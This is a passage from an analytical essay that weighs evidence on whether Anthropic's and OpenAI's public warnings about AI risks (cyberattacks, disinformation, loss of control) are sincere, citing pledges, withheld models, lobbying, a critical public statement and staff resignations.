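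Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is weak evidence about whether it believed its own warnings. A company that didn't believe them would drop a promise that threatened its business, but one that did might drop it too, if it thought that pausing would only hand the lead to somebody more reckless. The decision is much better evidence about the value of voluntary promises. People need a promise to pause most when competition is fierce, and Anthropic gave fierce competition as its reason for withdrawing the promise.

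Some of Anthropic's other decisions look like better evidence that its concerns are sincere. It held back Claude Mythos Preview in April, and in November it delayed training its next model. Both decisions required some sacrifice, though neither stopped it from competing for the lead.

Criticism grew harsher between those two decisions and the share sale. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the removal of the pause pledge. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

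The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have signed for the same reason. Someone who thinks extinction is likely may feel that Anthropic is betraying its principles, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary may just dislike the company. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic's staff are sincere. The accusation does describe the company's conduct largely accurately, because Amodei openly argues for staying at the frontier while warning about more advanced AI. Whether that is hypocrisy depends on whether his argument about careless rivals is right.

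OpenAI has a mixed record too. It shelved a model that failed alignment tests, but it had also dissolved Campbell's team, and it has lobbied against mandatory outside audits in several states. The lobbying fits poorly with the theory that AI companies spread fear to get favorable rules. Audits cost money and would burden small competitors more than OpenAI, so a company trying to keep out newcomers should welcome them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that applied only to very expensive models. The companies seem to have cared more about avoiding regulation than about burdening competitors with it.

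Government attention can hurt a company that warns about its own products. In June 2026 the White House invoked national security powers to force two Anthropic models offline worldwide, The Next Web reported. If Anthropic's warnings were a plan to get friendly regulation, the plan had side effects that hurt the company. This doesn't fully rule out that motive, since people can choose a strategy that then goes wrong.

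### Is each fear equally sincere?

On **cyberattacks**, the companies have the strongest commercial motive to exaggerate. Coxon, who had less commercial motive, went further than the tests justify when he wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" (Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). But the fear dates back to at least 2018, when Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic together, helped write a long report predicting that AI would make hacking cheaper and easier to automate.

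Anthropic and OpenAI have also acted on the concern themselves. After finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography, both sped up the replacement of their own systems. That work is expensive and tedious, and a company that only wanted publicity could have skipped it. The companies' sincerity matters least here, because outsiders can run the tests themselves.

The 2018 report also warned about **disinformation**, and OpenAI's staff held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because of this risk. That meant giving up prestige, so their concern was probably sincere. Since then, the company has dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks and launched Sora. If OpenAI's leaders still fear disinformation, they don't fear it enough to give up much revenue. The closest thing to a sacrifice showing that staff still fear it is Zoë Hitzig's resignation over advertising in ChatGPT, but she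 was worried about manipulation by the company itself.

The evidence of sincerity is strongest for loss of control. Legg and Altman wrote about it before they could profit from it, Sutskever discussed a version of it in private, and Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up or risked money over it. Neither marketing nor a wish for favorable rules can explain all of that.

Conformity is harder to dismiss, because outsiders can't yet test the central prediction and insiders hear it from one another every day. Coxon saw some of this among his colleagues. He told Axios that they sometimes showed "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped them justify pushing ahead. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he resigned partly because he expected that it would have to. If a group can talk itself into an exaggerated fear of its rivals,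 it might do the same with its fear of AI, and its members would still sincerely believe what they say.
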